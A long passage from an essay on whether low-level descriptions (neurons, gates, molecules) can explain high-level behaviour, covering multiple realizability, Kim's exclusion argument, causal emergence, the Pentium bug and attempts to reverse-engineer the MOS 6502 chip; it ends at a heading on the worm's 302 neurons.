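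Researchers can use drugs to make a temporary change in healthy people. In *Serotonin selectively influences moral judgment and behavior through effects on harm aversion*, Crockett, Clark and colleagues (2010) gave volunteers citalopram, an antidepressant that increases the effect of serotonin, a chemical that carries signals between neurons. They compared it with a placebo and with atomoxetine, which acts on a different chemical, noradrenaline. According to NEJM Clinician, the experiment was a double-blind crossover with 24 volunteers, in which each person took the treatments on separate occasions and neither the volunteers nor the experimenters knew which was which.

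People on citalopram were more likely to judge it wrong to harm one person to save several, but only if the harm was emotionally vivid. They also rejected fewer unfair offers in the ultimatum game, where a rejection causes the other player a loss. Both effects were stronger in people with high empathy. Crockett and colleagues concluded that serotonin increases people's aversion to personally harming others.

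In a later experiment with real pain, Crockett, Siegel and colleagues (2015) offered people money in exchange for electric shocks to themselves or to a stranger (*Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm in Moral Decision Making*). In one part, 89 people took citalopram or a placebo, and in another, 86 took levodopa, which increases dopamine, or a placebo. People normally demand more money to hurt a stranger than to be hurt themselves. Citalopram made them less willing to hurt either person, while levodopa reduced the extra reluctance to hurt the stranger.

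These experiments give considerable support to lower-level explanation. A doctor cannot use LIDA's proposers and objectors to find out whether an antidepressant might affect a patient's moral choices. Evidence from the brain can also help settle disputes between higher-level theories. Brain scans had shown activity in emotional areas during moral judgment but could not show whether the emotion was a cause or a result, so researchers turned to studies of patients and drugs. Yet serotonin has many effects, and to explain why more of it changes people's answers about a footbridge but not about a switch, the researchers had to refer to harm, who causes it and how people feel about it. The drug studies therefore support an explanation that uses both levels.

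### Explaining a judgment and justifying it

None of these experiments shows whether it is right to push the man. Explaining a moral judgment means describing its causes, while justifying it means giving reasons to think it is correct. Koenigs and colleagues found that their patients judged differently from other people, but showing who judged better would take a moral argument. Churchland accepts this limit. He compares moral thought with science and points out that even a complete theory of the brain would not be a theory of how stars evolve or how to distribute wealth justly.

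Facts can still matter to a moral decision. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a demolition crew whose heat sensor detects a person inside a factory they are about to blow up. The sensor reading gives them a reason to stop, but only together with the moral premise that they shouldn't kill innocent people. Psychological facts need a moral premise too, and the right one is often less obvious.

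Joshua Greene has argued from brain scans that people should distrust judgments that forbid harming one person to save several, because these judgments come from emotional processes. He later accepted that judgments permitting such harm also involve emotion. Selim Berker objects that Greene never gives a convincing premise linking the brain findings to his moral conclusion. The premise that emotional judgments are unreliable would need its own defence, especially since patients whose emotional responses are impaired by ventromedial damage often have poor social judgment.

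A bridging premise is easier to find when people's judgments depend on something that clearly doesn't matter. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two responses to a disease that threatened 600 lives. One would save 200 people for certain, and the other had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. People preferred the certain option by about three to one. When that option was described as letting 400 people die, the preference almost exactly reversed. The wording makes no difference to anyone's survival, so at least one set of answers must be mistaken, though the experiment doesn't show which.

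Awad and colleagues try to connect explanation and justification through reflective equilibrium, a method in which people adjust their principles and their judgments about particular cases until the two agree. Their example is an algorithm that matches donated kidneys to patients. Its designers might begin with the principle of performing as many transplants as possible. Several sets of matches may achieve the same total, so the designers could use ordinary people's judgments about who should have priority to choose between them. If these judgments favour patients in better general health, the designers might then discover that the algorithm disadvantages poor patients, who are more likely to have other illnesses, and revise the rule.

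Designers can use surveys and models to learn what people prefer and what a rule will do. It is still a moral judgment to decide that disadvantaging the poor is a reason to change the rule, rather than an acceptable consequence of choosing healthier recipients. Awad and colleagues leave similar decisions to people in their discussion of scarce hospital beds. A program trained on past decisions might reveal that clinicians have been weighing something outside the official criteria, but ethicists and clinicians, with advice from the public, would have to decide whether it was a sound consideration or a bias.

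## The argument that low-level descriptions cannot explain high-level behaviour

People who say that neurons, gates or code cannot explain what a mind or machine does may mean that the behaviour does not follow from the low-level facts, that deriving it from them would take too long, or that even a finished derivation would not explain it.

The till's behaviour does follow from low-level facts, or nobody could simulate it from its voltages. The philosopher Hilary Putnam thought that social facts were different. He argued that nobody could deduce from the structure of brains that capitalism exists, because its existence also depends on circumstances that are accidental from the standpoint of physics. In *Putnam on reductionism*, Lugg replies that physicists need such circumstances too. The pressure of a gas depends on its container as well as its molecules, yet people still say that physicists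 have reduced the gas laws to the behaviour of molecules. Similarly, someone deriving a shopper's bill can add facts about the shop to facts about the chip.

The objection that low-level descriptions take too much work to use is often justified. Two 64-bit prices can form about 3.4 × 10³⁸ pairs, and a computer that checked a billion billion pairs per second would need about ten trillion years to confirm that a till adds them all correctly. But an engineer can avoid this by proving that one adder works and that each adder passes its carry to the next. The work required depends on the available methods and computers, so it may decrease. The objection also concerns what people can work out, not whether the low-level description would explain the behaviour if they did.

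The claim that a derivation would not explain the behaviour is more interesting, because it would still apply to someone with unlimited time and perfect measurements. The argument for it has three premises:

1. The behaviour is a regularity that systems with different parts share.
2. To explain a regularity is to state what it depends on and to omit what it doesn't depend on.
3. A list of the states of neurons, gates or code does not single out what the regularity depends on.

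If all three are true, such a list may imply the behaviour without explaining it.

### Examples in favour of the argument

Putnam's best-known example is a rigid square peg, slightly less than an inch across, that passes through a square hole one inch wide but not through a round hole one inch in diameter. If the peg is 0.95 inches across, its diagonal is about 1.34 inches, so its corners hit the edge of the round hole. Putnam allowed that someone could deduce this result from a description of every particle in the peg and the board. He denied that the deduction would explain the result, because an explanation has to bring out the relevant features and not bury them in irrelevant information. The geometric explanation also applies to brass and oak pegs, although their particles are quite different.

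In *Special Sciences*, Fodor (1974) argued that whole sciences depend on regularities like this. His example was Gresham's law, usually summarised as "bad money drives out good". If two coins have the same face value but one contains more silver, people spend the one with less silver and keep the other. Fodor accepted that every exchange of money is a physical event. But people can pay with strings of shell beads, banknotes or cheques, so he argued that a physical description covering them all would be "wildly disjunctive", a long list of alternatives joined by "or".

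Fodor thought this prevented a reduction of economics to physics in the strict sense that many philosophers had in mind. Suppose a law of economics has the form "S₁ brings about S₂". To reduce it, physicists would need physical kinds P₁ and P₂ that by law always accompany S₁ and S₂ respectively, and a physical law that P₁ brings about P₂. If S₁ is an exchange of money, the only candidate for P₁ is the long list, and Fodor doubted that such lists can appear in laws. For example, it is a law that sunlight on green plants produces carbohydrates, and a law that friction produces heat, but it doesn't seem to be a law that either sunlight on green plants or friction produces either carbohydrates or heat.

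Economists could avoid listing every physical form of money by treating each form as a separate kind. They would then have one law for shell beads and another for cheques, but no law for money in general. Fodor concluded that psychology and economics would exist even if everyone could see brains directly. He thought these sciences classify things in ways that physics and neurology do not, and that some important regularities appear only in those classifications.

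Stephen Yablo applied similar reasoning to single causes. *Proportionality* (2021), a Brains Blog post by the philosopher James Woodward, describes Yablo's example of a pigeon, Sophie, trained to peck only at red targets. When she pecks at a scarlet target, it is better to say that the target's being red caused the peck than that its being scarlet did. Citing scarlet as the cause would wrongly imply that she would not have pecked at another shade of red, and citing the fact that the target was coloured would be too broad, since she ignores green.

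In *The Seven Habits of Highly Effective Thinkers*, Yablo says that one possible cause *x* screens off another, *y*, from an effect if the effect would still have happened had *x* occurred without *y*. Sophie would have pecked if the target had been red without being scarlet, so red screens off scarlet. She would not have pecked if it had been coloured without being red, so being coloured does not screen off red. Yablo requires a cause to screen off more specific versions of itself and not to be screened off by a less specific one. Red passes this test. If a headache would have made someone wince whichever neurons had realized it, the headache also passes, but the exact pattern of neurons fails because the headache screens it off.

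In *True Believers* (1981), Daniel Dennett imagined Martian physicists who can predict every movement on Earth from the motions of particles, without needing high-level descriptions. When a stockbroker orders shares, they can predict each movement of his fingers on the telephone and each vibration of his vocal cords. But if they don't see him as someone who wants to buy shares, they miss the fact that countless other movements and sounds would have had the same effect on the market.

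In another of Dennett's scenes, a woman answers the telephone and tells her husband to bring wine when he drives home with his boss. A human observer predicts that a car will arrive with two people and a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction through an enormous calculation, and can't understand how the human did it so easily. He knows everything that will happen, but not which changes to the telephone call would have left the dinner unaffected.

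### Whether the different systems share a regularity

In *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction* (1992), Jaegwon Kim grants that different creatures realize pain in different ways, but argues that this is a problem for psychology. He compares pain to jade, which people once took to be a single mineral but is actually two, jadeite and nephrite, with different structures. Suppose millions of samples have confirmed that jade is green, but all of them turn out to be jadeite. We would have excellent evidence about jadeite and none about nephrite. "Jade is green" is therefore two laws joined together, and each needs its own evidence.

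If evidence could spread across such a mixture, Kim points out, green emeralds would confirm that rubies are green. Every green emerald is also a green member of the class "emeralds and rubies", so it would help confirm that everything in the class is green, including the rubies. Kim accepts some classes described with "or", such as "African emeralds and other emeralds", because their members are similar in the ways that matter.

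Kim then considers the possible law that sharp pains at random intervals cause anxiety. Psychologists might confirm it in thousands of people, but it would hold because of how human brains are wired. The human evidence therefore gives little reason to expect anxiety in Martians with different wiring. Kim concludes that there could be a science of human pain and another of reptile pain, but no unified science of pain. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and Multiple Realizability*, Kim reversed the usual argument. McClamrock's *Emergence Unscathed* rejects Kim's conclusion, which would undermine a widespread assumption of cognitive science.

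Kim's argument is convincing when the different realizers share only a name. But sometimes different materials have a reason to behave alike. Makers of mechanical and electronic tills both reject any design whose total depends on the order of the goods, so a thousand tests of electronic tills give us some reason to expect the same results from a mechanical one. Natural selection might do something similar for pain, because animals that fail to avoid injury tend to leave fewer offspring. This would support a general law that pain makes animals avoid its source. It would give much less support to the law about anxiety, so Kim may be right about some psychological laws and wrong about others.

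Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro dispute the same premise from the opposite direction. In *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016), they doubt that different brains realize the same mental states in relevantly different ways nearly as often as philosophers assume. They count a difference as relevant only if it is a difference in mechanism, such as the one between a winged corkscrew and a waiter's corkscrew.

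Polger and Shapiro examine an experiment in which Mriganka Sur and his colleagues operated on newborn ferrets so that signals from the eyes went to the part of the brain that normally handles sound. The ferrets could use these signals to see, which looks like evidence that auditory tissue can realize vision. Polger and Shapiro point out that the rewired tissue developed much of the organisation of normal visual tissue, and that the ferrets saw less well than normal. The experiment may therefore show one kind of mechanism growing in an unusual place.

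A defender of high-level explanation could fall back on variation within one brain, where a person can hold the same belief while individual neurons fire differently from day to day. But if the differences are too small to count as different mechanisms, the best explanation might be a coarser description in neuroscience, such as the average activity of a group of cells, which would omit the irrelevant details without mentioning beliefs. The premise that different mechanisms can carry out the same high-level process is secure for computers, since the same procedure runs on gears and chips. For minds, it depends on comparisons between species, and now between people and machines. Fodor expected the machines to matter most, because a program with a person's psychology would have no neurons.

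### Whether an explanation must leave things out

Elliott Sober replied to Putnam in *The Multiple Realizability Argument against Reductionism* (1999) that an explanation with unnecessary detail is still an explanation, and may be a deeper one. Putnam's geometrical explanation assumes that the peg is rigid. Someone who knows how the atoms hold together can also explain why the peg does not bend and pass through the round hole. The geometrical explanation covers more pegs, but Sober saw no objective rule for preferring its breadth to the depth of the atomic one, because scientists want both.

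Lugg had argued similarly that Putnam's opponents can say any correct derivation is an explanation, and that leaving out irrelevant detail only makes it more revealing. Even if Putnam is right about what "explain" means, reduction may require only that one theory follows from another.

Yablo's principle also runs into difficulty as a strict rule about causes. Shapiro and Sober consider a quantity *Y* that is 6 whenever *X* is either 3 or 22. Suppose *X* is 3 and *Y* is 6. Under a strict rule, we could not say that the value 3 was the cause, because 22 would have had the same effect. That seems wrong, and Woodward agrees, so he treats proportionality as a matter of degree. On his account, "scarlet caused the peck" is true, but it is a worse explanation than "red caused the peck" because it omits that other reds would have worked. The claim that any colour would have caused the peck is false.

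With these corrections, the premise no longer requires an explanation to omit every irrelevant detail. An engineer might describe a brass peg down to its atoms and add that an oak one would have behaved the same way. Her account would be long, but it would contain everything in Putnam's. It would satisfy the premise because she says which details make a difference.

John Bickle thinks molecular neuroscience already explains memory in low-level terms. In *Philosophy and Neuroscience* (2003), he describes how a brief experience can produce a lasting memory. Repeated signals raise the level of a small molecule, cyclic AMP, inside a neuron. This activates an enzyme called PKA, which helps activate a protein called CREB. CREB switches on genes whose products strengthen the neuron's connections for days. Researchers altered mice so that they had too little working CREB, then gave them a shock in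 a chamber. Soon afterwards the mice froze when they returned to the chamber, as normal mice do, but a day later they froze much less.

This molecular account does more than list states, because the researchers changed one component and long-term memory failed while short-term memory survived. Similar molecules do the same job in sea slugs and fruit flies, so a low-level explanation can also be general. Bickle concludes that once such an account is complete, psychological accounts of how memories become permanent are useful mainly for guiding research.

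Bickle's case is strong as an explanation of why memories last, but weaker on what the animal remembers. CREB also helps control sugar production in the liver, so its presence doesn't make a process a memory. To explain why a mouse freezes in one chamber but not in the one next door, we have to find out which cells respond to which chamber. Bickle could call that a low-level fact too, since cells are physical, but he would then be identifying neural activity by what it represents, as Churchland does.

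### Whether brains separate into levels

The premise that a list of low-level states does not single out what matters is true, but it applies to high-level lists too. A list of everything a person believes would not single out the belief that made her call a taxi. Neuroscientists damage, stimulate or block parts of the brain to learn what depends on what, and don't normally offer lists as explanations. Fodor himself allowed that neurological theory might explain why very different neural events have the same effect on behaviour.

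High-level explanation still has an advantage if a system divides into parts whose inner workings people can ignore, as programmers ignore logic circuits. *Artifacts and levels of abstraction* (2022), a review from the University of Edinburgh, argues that scientists borrowed this view of systems from machines, and that brains may not fit it. It notes that Marr explained all three of his levels with a cash register before turning to neuroscience, and it connects them with an engineer's steps of deciding what a device should do, working out how, and then building it.

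Herbert Simon had offered a reason to expect the same organisation in living things. He imagined two watchmakers whose customers keep interrupting them. Each watch has 1,000 parts, and there is a 1% chance of an interruption each time a watchmaker adds one. One watchmaker's unfinished watch falls apart whenever he stops, so he finishes about one attempt in 23,000. The other builds stable units of ten parts and finishes about nine in ten of them. Simon inferred that evolution could produce complex organisms only from stable, fairly independent units.

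According to the review, evolution may not work so much like a watchmaker. It cites William Bechtel and Leonardo Bich, who think natural selection tends to produce tangled systems in which parts at any level can influence each other. Parts often take on new jobs through evolution while keeping their old ones. Neurons also don't automatically form larger units. The philosopher John Haugeland pointed out that a radio's tuner has a narrow job and only a few connections to the rest of the radio, unlike an arbitrary group of the radio's resistors and transistors.

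In a computer, engineers can usually separate the properties that carry information from those that hold the machine together. The review reports Peter Godfrey-Smith's argument that a cell's own signalling and self-maintenance may matter to thought in their own right. Glial cells show how hard it is to separate the two in the brain. Researchers long regarded these numerous cells as support for neurons, a view that now appears to be wrong.

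If so, a psychologist who ignores the chemistry may be omitting something that matters. The review suggests that scientists may still need simplified levels, because human understanding is limited and a molecule-by-molecule description would overwhelm them, but that they should admit the simplicity may not be in the brain. Fodor, by contrast, held that high-level regularities exist whether or not anyone needs them. Neither view can be right about every system. Which one fits a particular system depends on whether the low-level details help explain its behaviour once the high-level variables are taken into account.

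### Kim's exclusion argument

Kim also argued that high-level states cannot cause anything if they are distinct from the physical states that realize them. Yablo illustrates the principle with a scene from Ray Bradbury's novel *Dandelion Wine*, in which a boy stands in a cupola at dawn and orders the town to wake up. Windows light up and the courthouse clock strikes. The clock's wheels already guarantee that it will strike, so the boy's order contributes nothing.

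The boy's own finger presents the same problem. It points east when he decides to point east, but a state of his brain is enough to make the finger move. If the decision is not that brain state, it seems as irrelevant to his finger as his order is to the clock. The argument can be set out as follows:

1. A physical state realizes the decision, but the two are distinct.
2. The physical state is sufficient to cause the movement.
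3. If one state is sufficient for an effect, a distinct state does not also cause it, except in unusual cases where two independent causes coincide.
4. The decision therefore does not cause the movement.

If Kim's argument is sound, a psychologist who cites a decision may describe a useful pattern, but she has not named a cause. This problem is separate from the dispute about omitting detail.

The argument proves more than most people will accept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* explains that it applies to any property that different physical states can realize, so it also casts doubt on the causes that biologists and geologists describe. Fodor and Lynne Rudder Baker find this encouraging, since we are confident that those sciences describe causes. Louise Antony warns that this confidence can be challenged, and it doesn't show which step of the argument is wrong.

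Some philosophers deny that a decision is distinct from the physical state that realises it. Pain in humans, for example, might simply be a state of the human brain, and pain in octopuses a state of the octopus brain. Pain and the brain state could not then compete as causes, because they would be the same thing. But pain would no longer be a single kind, just as jade, in Kim's comparison, is two different minerals.

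Others say that the brain state and the mental state are distinct and cause different features of the behaviour. When someone hails a taxi, the details of her brain state explain the exact path of her arm, while her belief that a taxi is coming explains why the movement was a hailing. But the brain state causes the arm movement, which in those circumstances amounts to hailing a taxi, so the hailing still seems to have two sufficient causes.

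A more promising reply is that the decision's causal powers are included in those of the brain state. If Gus steps on Lilian's toe, Gus and his foot both hurt her, but she is hurt only once, and Gus is still responsible. In Yablo's version, a scarlet target is enough to make Sophie peck, but its redness is still relevant because being red is part of being scarlet.

*Crimson brain, red mind* (2008) objects that mental states are not related to brain states as red is to scarlet. Nothing can be scarlet and crimson all over at once, for instance, whereas different physical states that realize the same mental state need not exclude each other. *Mental Causation and the Determination Relation* also finds Yablo's observations weaker than he thought, but takes them to point towards a better answer, in which causes explain why one thing happened rather than another. The reply to Kim needs only a relation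 close enough that the two causes are not independent, and realization appears to be such a relation even if it doesn't perfectly match the relation between colours.

Kim's supporters can try to isolate the real cause with a thought experiment. Suppose Gus decides to turn on a light, and we keep all the physical properties of his decision but remove the fact that it was a decision. His finger would presumably still press the switch, so the fact that it was a decision seems irrelevant. Ernest LePore and Barry Loewer reply that the same test would make his brain state irrelevant too, because Gus would also have pressed the switch if he had made the same decision with a slightly different brain state. Woodward's more basic objection is that nobody can change a high-level state while keeping fixed everything that realizes it.

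### When low-level detail stops mattering

Woodward's own condition, in *Explanatory Autonomy*, turns the dispute into something that experiments can decide. It relies on interventions, which set one variable from outside to see what else changes. Suppose *X* is a high-level variable, *Y* is the low-level detail and *E* is the effect. *Y* is irrelevant to *E* once we know *X* if:

- interventions that change *X* can change *E*;
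- interventions that change *Y* can also change *E*; and
- when *X* stays at a fixed value, no change in *Y* that is compatible with that value changes *E*.

In Sophie's case, *X* is whether the target is red, *Y* is its exact shade and *E* is whether she pecks. Changing the shade from scarlet to emerald stops her pecking, so the shade is relevant on its own. But if the target stays red, changing the shade makes no difference. If trainers had rewarded a pigeon only for pecking at scarlet, she would ignore some red targets. Her case would fail the test, and "scarlet" would explain her pecking better than "red".

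Whether a high-level description is enough also depends on the effect being explained. A small drift in the till's voltages doesn't change the total but does change how much power the till uses, so a high-level description is enough to explain the total but not the power use. The condition doesn't favour psychology by definition, since a coarse neural variable might meet it when a belief doesn't. Researchers who study neural networks use a related but more demanding test called causal abstraction.

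In *Quantifying Causal Emergence Shows That Macro Can Beat Micro* (2013), Erik Hoel, Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi try to measure whether a higher level of description can be more informative than a lower one. They use a quantity called effective information, which measures how much an experimenter learns about a system's next state by setting its present state, if they set each possible state equally often.

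One example is a system with four states, A, B, C and D. From A, B or C, it moves at random to A, B or C. Once in D, it stays there.

| Present state | Chance of A next | Chance of B next | Chance of C next | Chance of D next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| B | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| C | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If the experimenter sets each state a quarter of the time, each state also comes next a quarter of the time. An observer who doesn't know the present state therefore has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of uncertainty about the next one. If she knows the system is in A, B or C, she still has log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. If she knows it is in D, she has none. Her average remaining uncertainty is 3/4 × 1.58 ≈ 1.19 bits, so the effective information is 2 − 1.19 = 0.81 bits.

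Merging A, B and C gives one high-level state, M. The system then stays in whichever of M or D it starts in. If the experimenter sets each of these half the time, the observer starts with 1 bit of uncertainty about the next state, and knowing the present state removes all of it, so the effective information is 1 bit. Hoel calls such a gain over the low-level description causal emergence, and takes it to show that the higher level can have more causal power.

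The objection is that the experimenter has changed the interventions as well as the description. At the low level, she put the system in A, B or C three-quarters of the time. At the high level, she put it in M, the group made up of those three states, only half the time. If she matches the high-level proportions at the low level, using A, B and C a sixth of the time each and D half the time, the low level also gives 1 bit. If she instead sets M three-quarters of the time, the high level gives only 0.81 bits.

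Frederick Eberhardt and Lin Lin Lee raise this kind of objection in *Causal Emergence* (2022). Hoel chooses each state equally often so that the result reflects how the system works rather than which states it visits most. But what counts as "equally often" depends on how we divide up the states, and that division is what is in dispute. For any single set of interventions, merging states can never increase the information. The example does show that a shorter description, which merges A, B and C, predicts whether the system will be in D as well as the longer one does. The details it leaves out are irrelevant to that prediction in Woodward's sense.

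### The Pentium division bug

High-level descriptions fail when a low-level detail they treat as irrelevant affects the result. In 1994, the mathematician Thomas Nicely was using several computers to add up the reciprocals of certain prime numbers, and one with Intel's new Pentium processor gave a slightly different answer. He traced the difference to an error in how the processor did division. For 4,195,835 ÷ 3,145,727, the right answer begins 1.33382, but the chip gave 1.33374.

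Nicely's description of the calculation could not explain this. The chip divided one digit at a time, as in long division. At each step it used the leading bits of the divisor and remainder to look up the next digit in a table built into the hardware. Five cells that should have contained 2 contained 0. When a division reached one of them, the chip chose the wrong digit, and the later steps could not correct it. Most divisions never reached those cells. Intel estimated that a user would see an error once in nine billion random divisions.

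Describing the Pentium as dividing therefore predicted its behaviour very well but did not help explain its errors. Fodor expected this pattern, because he thought the laws of psychology and economics have exceptions that scientists explain at a lower level. A psychologist can say that people who want a drink and see one tend to reach for it, but may need a neurologist to explain why someone with a damaged nerve does not.

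Even so, the explanation of the bug is well above the level of particles. It involves a table, a digit and a remainder, but not how the transistors stored the zeros. A programmer who copied the faulty table into a simulation on another computer would get the same wrong answers.

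## Three systems whose low-level structure has been mapped

Researchers have nearly complete maps of the parts of an old computer chip, a tiny worm and a fruit fly's brain. The philosophical argument holds that a list of low-level states does not single out what a system's behaviour depends on. If so, someone with such a map could still find the behaviour hard to explain. This has largely been true of the chip and the worm, but researchers have used the fly's wiring to make some accurate predictions.

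### Lazebnik's radio

The chip experiment developed from a humorous essay, *Can a biologist fix a radio?*, in which Lazebnik (2002) asked how biologists would repair a broken transistor radio. The radio had about a hundred components, roughly as many as there are molecules in a fairly complex cell signalling pathway. Engineers understand radios completely, so he could use one to test the methods of biology on a problem with a known answer.

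In his story, the biologists buy a large supply of working radios and remove the parts one at a time. Removing one wire stops the music, and they find that it leads to a long metal object, which they name the Most Important Component. A student in another laboratory finds that some radios work without this object but need a piece of graphite, the Really Important Component. The two camps argue until someone finds a switch that determines which component the radio needs. The components are presumably two aerials for different wavebands, but nobody learns what an aerial does.

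These methods would sometimes be enough to fix the radio, for example if one part had burnt out. They would probably fail if a tunable part was set wrongly, because the setting doesn't show in the part's appearance or its connections. Lazebnik thought an engineer would succeed thanks to a better language. A circuit diagram gives the important quantities for each component in standard symbols, and engineers can recognise familiar groups in it, such as an amplifier. The diagram is still a description in terms of resistors and capacitors, so his complaint was not that biologists worked at too low a level. (He had lost the diagram for his own radio, which partly explained why it was still broken.)

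### A perfectly simulated chip

Jonas and Kording wanted a harder test, so they replaced the radio with the MOS 6502, a processor used in the Apple I and the Commodore 64 and, in nearly identical form, in the Atari games console. A team called Visual6502 had dissolved the chip's packaging in hot sulphuric acid, photographed the silicon through a microscope and traced the connections of 3,510 transistors. The photographs did not capture another 1,018 transistors, which pull wires up to a high voltage, so the team inferred them from the rest of the circuit. The resulting simulation tracks every transistor and wire and can run Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

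*The Neurophysiology of Classical Computation*, by Jonas, describes the problem the project was meant to avoid. Neuroscientists can't test their methods of analysis without suitable data, and they can't tell whether their data are suitable without methods they trust. With the chip, they could compare their results with the right answer. Jonas and Kording took that answer to be the description electrical engineering students learn, from instructions and registers down to adders and gates. Engineers also know how each module's output depends on its input. Jonas and Kording regarded locating a function as only the beginning of such an understanding.

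To imitate brain damage, they forced one transistor at a time to stay on and checked whether the chip still drew the first frame of each game. For 1,565 transistors this made no difference, and for 1,560 it stopped all three games. It stopped two games for another 200 transistors and a single game for 186. (These counts add up to 3,511, one more than the stated number of transistors.)

Jonas and Kording call it grossly misleading to conclude that the chip has "Donkey Kong transistors", because the transistors carry out simple functions, such as parts of an adder, that any program can use. A neuroscientist might reason the same way in calling a brain area the centre for a behaviour because only that behaviour needed it. Similarly, the till with the failed carry gets 47 + 38 wrong and 40 + 32 right, but the failed transistor does not specialise in the first sum.

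Neuroscientists also look for cells that respond to particular stimuli, as Hubel and Wiesel did with edges. Jonas and Kording treated each time a transistor switched on as a nerve impulse, and compared each transistor's activity with the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. A few transistors appeared to be strongly tuned to brightness. They show five of these, none of which is directly involved in setting the pixel's brightness. The transistors were probably busier at some stages of the game than at others, and the picture's brightness also varied between stages, which could explain the apparent tuning.

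The other analyses had similar results:

| Analysis | What it found in the chip | Why this fell short |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping transistors by their connections | Groups that store bits, invert signals or control registers | The groups did not reveal how the processor works |
| Correlations among 64 transistors | Very weak correlations between most pairs, but strong coordination across the whole set | Brains show the same pattern, and it does not indicate what either system is computing |
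| Average activity in each area of the chip | Rhythms that resemble brain waves | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Granger causality, which tests whether past activity in one area helps to predict activity in another | Some real influences, such as that of the registers on the accumulator, which holds results | In Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers |
| Dimension reduction, which summarises the activity of all the transistors in a few signals | Signals that follow the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing memory | These signals reveal little about how the chip processes information |

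Some of these findings were correct, and the grouping method had also worked on real nerve tissue. *Automatic discovery of cell types and microcircuitry from neural connectomics* (Jonas and Kording, 2015) used it to sort 950 cells from a mouse's retina into groups that closely matched the cell types anatomists recognise. But together the analyses did not explain how the chip computes. Jonas and Kording could also compare the six signals from the dimension reduction with 25 signals whose purpose they already knew. Neuroscientists have no such list, and without it the six signals could not have been labelled.

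According to Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*, Jonas got a split reaction when he presented the work at a workshop, and some people told him they had had the same idea ten years earlier. Brown (2014) had published a version of the idea as a thought experiment in *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, where a neuropsychologist examines a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows and concludes that the video card is necessary for video.

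### Engineers can read circuits

Jonas and Kording concluded that neuroscientists would not understand a microprocessor with their current approaches. This leaves open whether people with other approaches could understand one by starting from its transistors. The study is sometimes taken to show the broader claim that a system's wiring can't reveal what it computes. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) cites it under the heading "What Connectomics Cannot Recover" (connectomics is the mapping of neural wiring).

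Engineers have been doing something like this for decades, to check chips for tampering or to recover designs whose documentation is lost. *Stealing Maggie's Secrets* (2023) describes how one team found the arithmetic among a chip's many unlabelled gates. They looked for chains of gates that pass a carry from one to the next, then checked whether each chain behaved like an adder or a counter.

In *RTLREX*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave a language model tools for analysing circuits, and the model recovered exact high-level descriptions of all 30 circuits in a standard test. For one circuit, the tools initially found no formula that fitted. The model then tested cases where two of the inputs added up to 511 and to 512. The first sum contributed 511 to the result, but the second contributed −512. A ten-bit number with one bit reserved for the sign behaves this way because it can only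 hold values from −512 to 511. Once the description accounted for this, it matched the circuit for every possible input.

These circuits were easier than a 6502 because they stored nothing from one moment to the next. The field's published research is also less well supported than its successes suggest. In *SoK*, Karadağ, Klix and colleagues (2026) reviewed 187 papers on reverse engineering hardware. Only 30 had published materials such as software or images, and they could reproduce the key results of just seven. When they couldn't, it was usually because data or other materials were missing.

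Still, these examples show that facts about gates can lead to a high-level explanation. The engineers also had advantages that the neuroscientific methods seem to have lacked. They already knew what an adder was and how to recognise one, and they could choose inputs that would distinguish between two hypotheses. *The Giant Hippocampus* is more convincing when it attributes the failure to the lack of a theory about which structures do what. Jonas and Kording made much the same point when they wrote that they could have searched for adders if they had known the chip contained them.

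### A better experiment on the chip

Using games made the test harder because a game is a program stored outside the processor. The chip's wiring is the same whether it runs Donkey Kong or Pitfall, so analyzing the wiring alone could not explain why the gorilla in Donkey Kong throws barrels. The simulation also covered little more than the games' startup, because it ran too slowly for anyone to play for long and had no working controls.

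Jonas and Kording agree that simpler programs might have revealed more. A researcher could run one program that only adds numbers and another that only copies them, then look for transistors that only the first needs, many of which should belong to the adder. But neuroscientists cannot make a brain perform a single operation over and over, so simpler programs would have been a less realistic test of neuroscience's methods.

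In *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, Benster proposes working upward in stages. A researcher would first set the inputs of one transistor and record its output, then do the same for a few transistors at a time to identify the logic gates, and then for larger circuits such as adders. Together with the wiring diagram, these results might provide the description engineers wanted. The plan is reasonable for a chip, but Benster admits that it is much harder to apply to a brain, because nobody knows what the brain's modules are or whether they form a hierarchy.

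Kording later returned to the chip with Wang. In *Learning domain-specific causal discovery from time series* (Wang and Kording, 2022), they altered each transistor in the simulation and recorded which others changed within half a clock cycle. They used the results from half of the chip to train a neural network to recognise causal links from normal activity alone, then tested it on the other half. Real links were rare, with about 300 among 36,000 pairs in one stretch of the recording.

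The main measure was average precision, which is high when the pairs a method ranks as most likely to be linked are in fact linked. The trained network scored 0.48 on Donkey Kong, while correlation and Granger causality each scored 0.13. It did about as well on the other two games, which it had not trained on. So some of the original failure came from weak methods rather than from the data. But the network needed thousands of known links to learn from, which are much harder to obtain in a brain, and it found links between transistors rather than registers or adders. Wang and Kording also found that altering the same transistor could affect a large part of the chip at one moment and almost nothing at another, so even a correct list of links would not be a fixed diagram of how the chip works.

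It is unclear how far any of this applies to brains. Jonas and Kording expected the chip to be easier to understand, since it is small and deterministic and has only one type of transistor, whereas a human brain has hundreds of types of neuron. In some ways the chip may be harder to understand. It usually either crashes or keeps running when a part fails, but Benster describes an experiment on young zebrafish in which destroying small groups of neurons often changed the animals' swimming only slightly. The blog post *Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?* argues that evolution and learning can't reorganise a brain all at once, the way an engineer can redesign a chip, so the brain's internal activity is tied more closely to the animal's surroundings. If so, a neuron's response to faces is better evidence of the neuron's function than a transistor's response to brightness is of the transistor's.

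### The worm's 302 neurons

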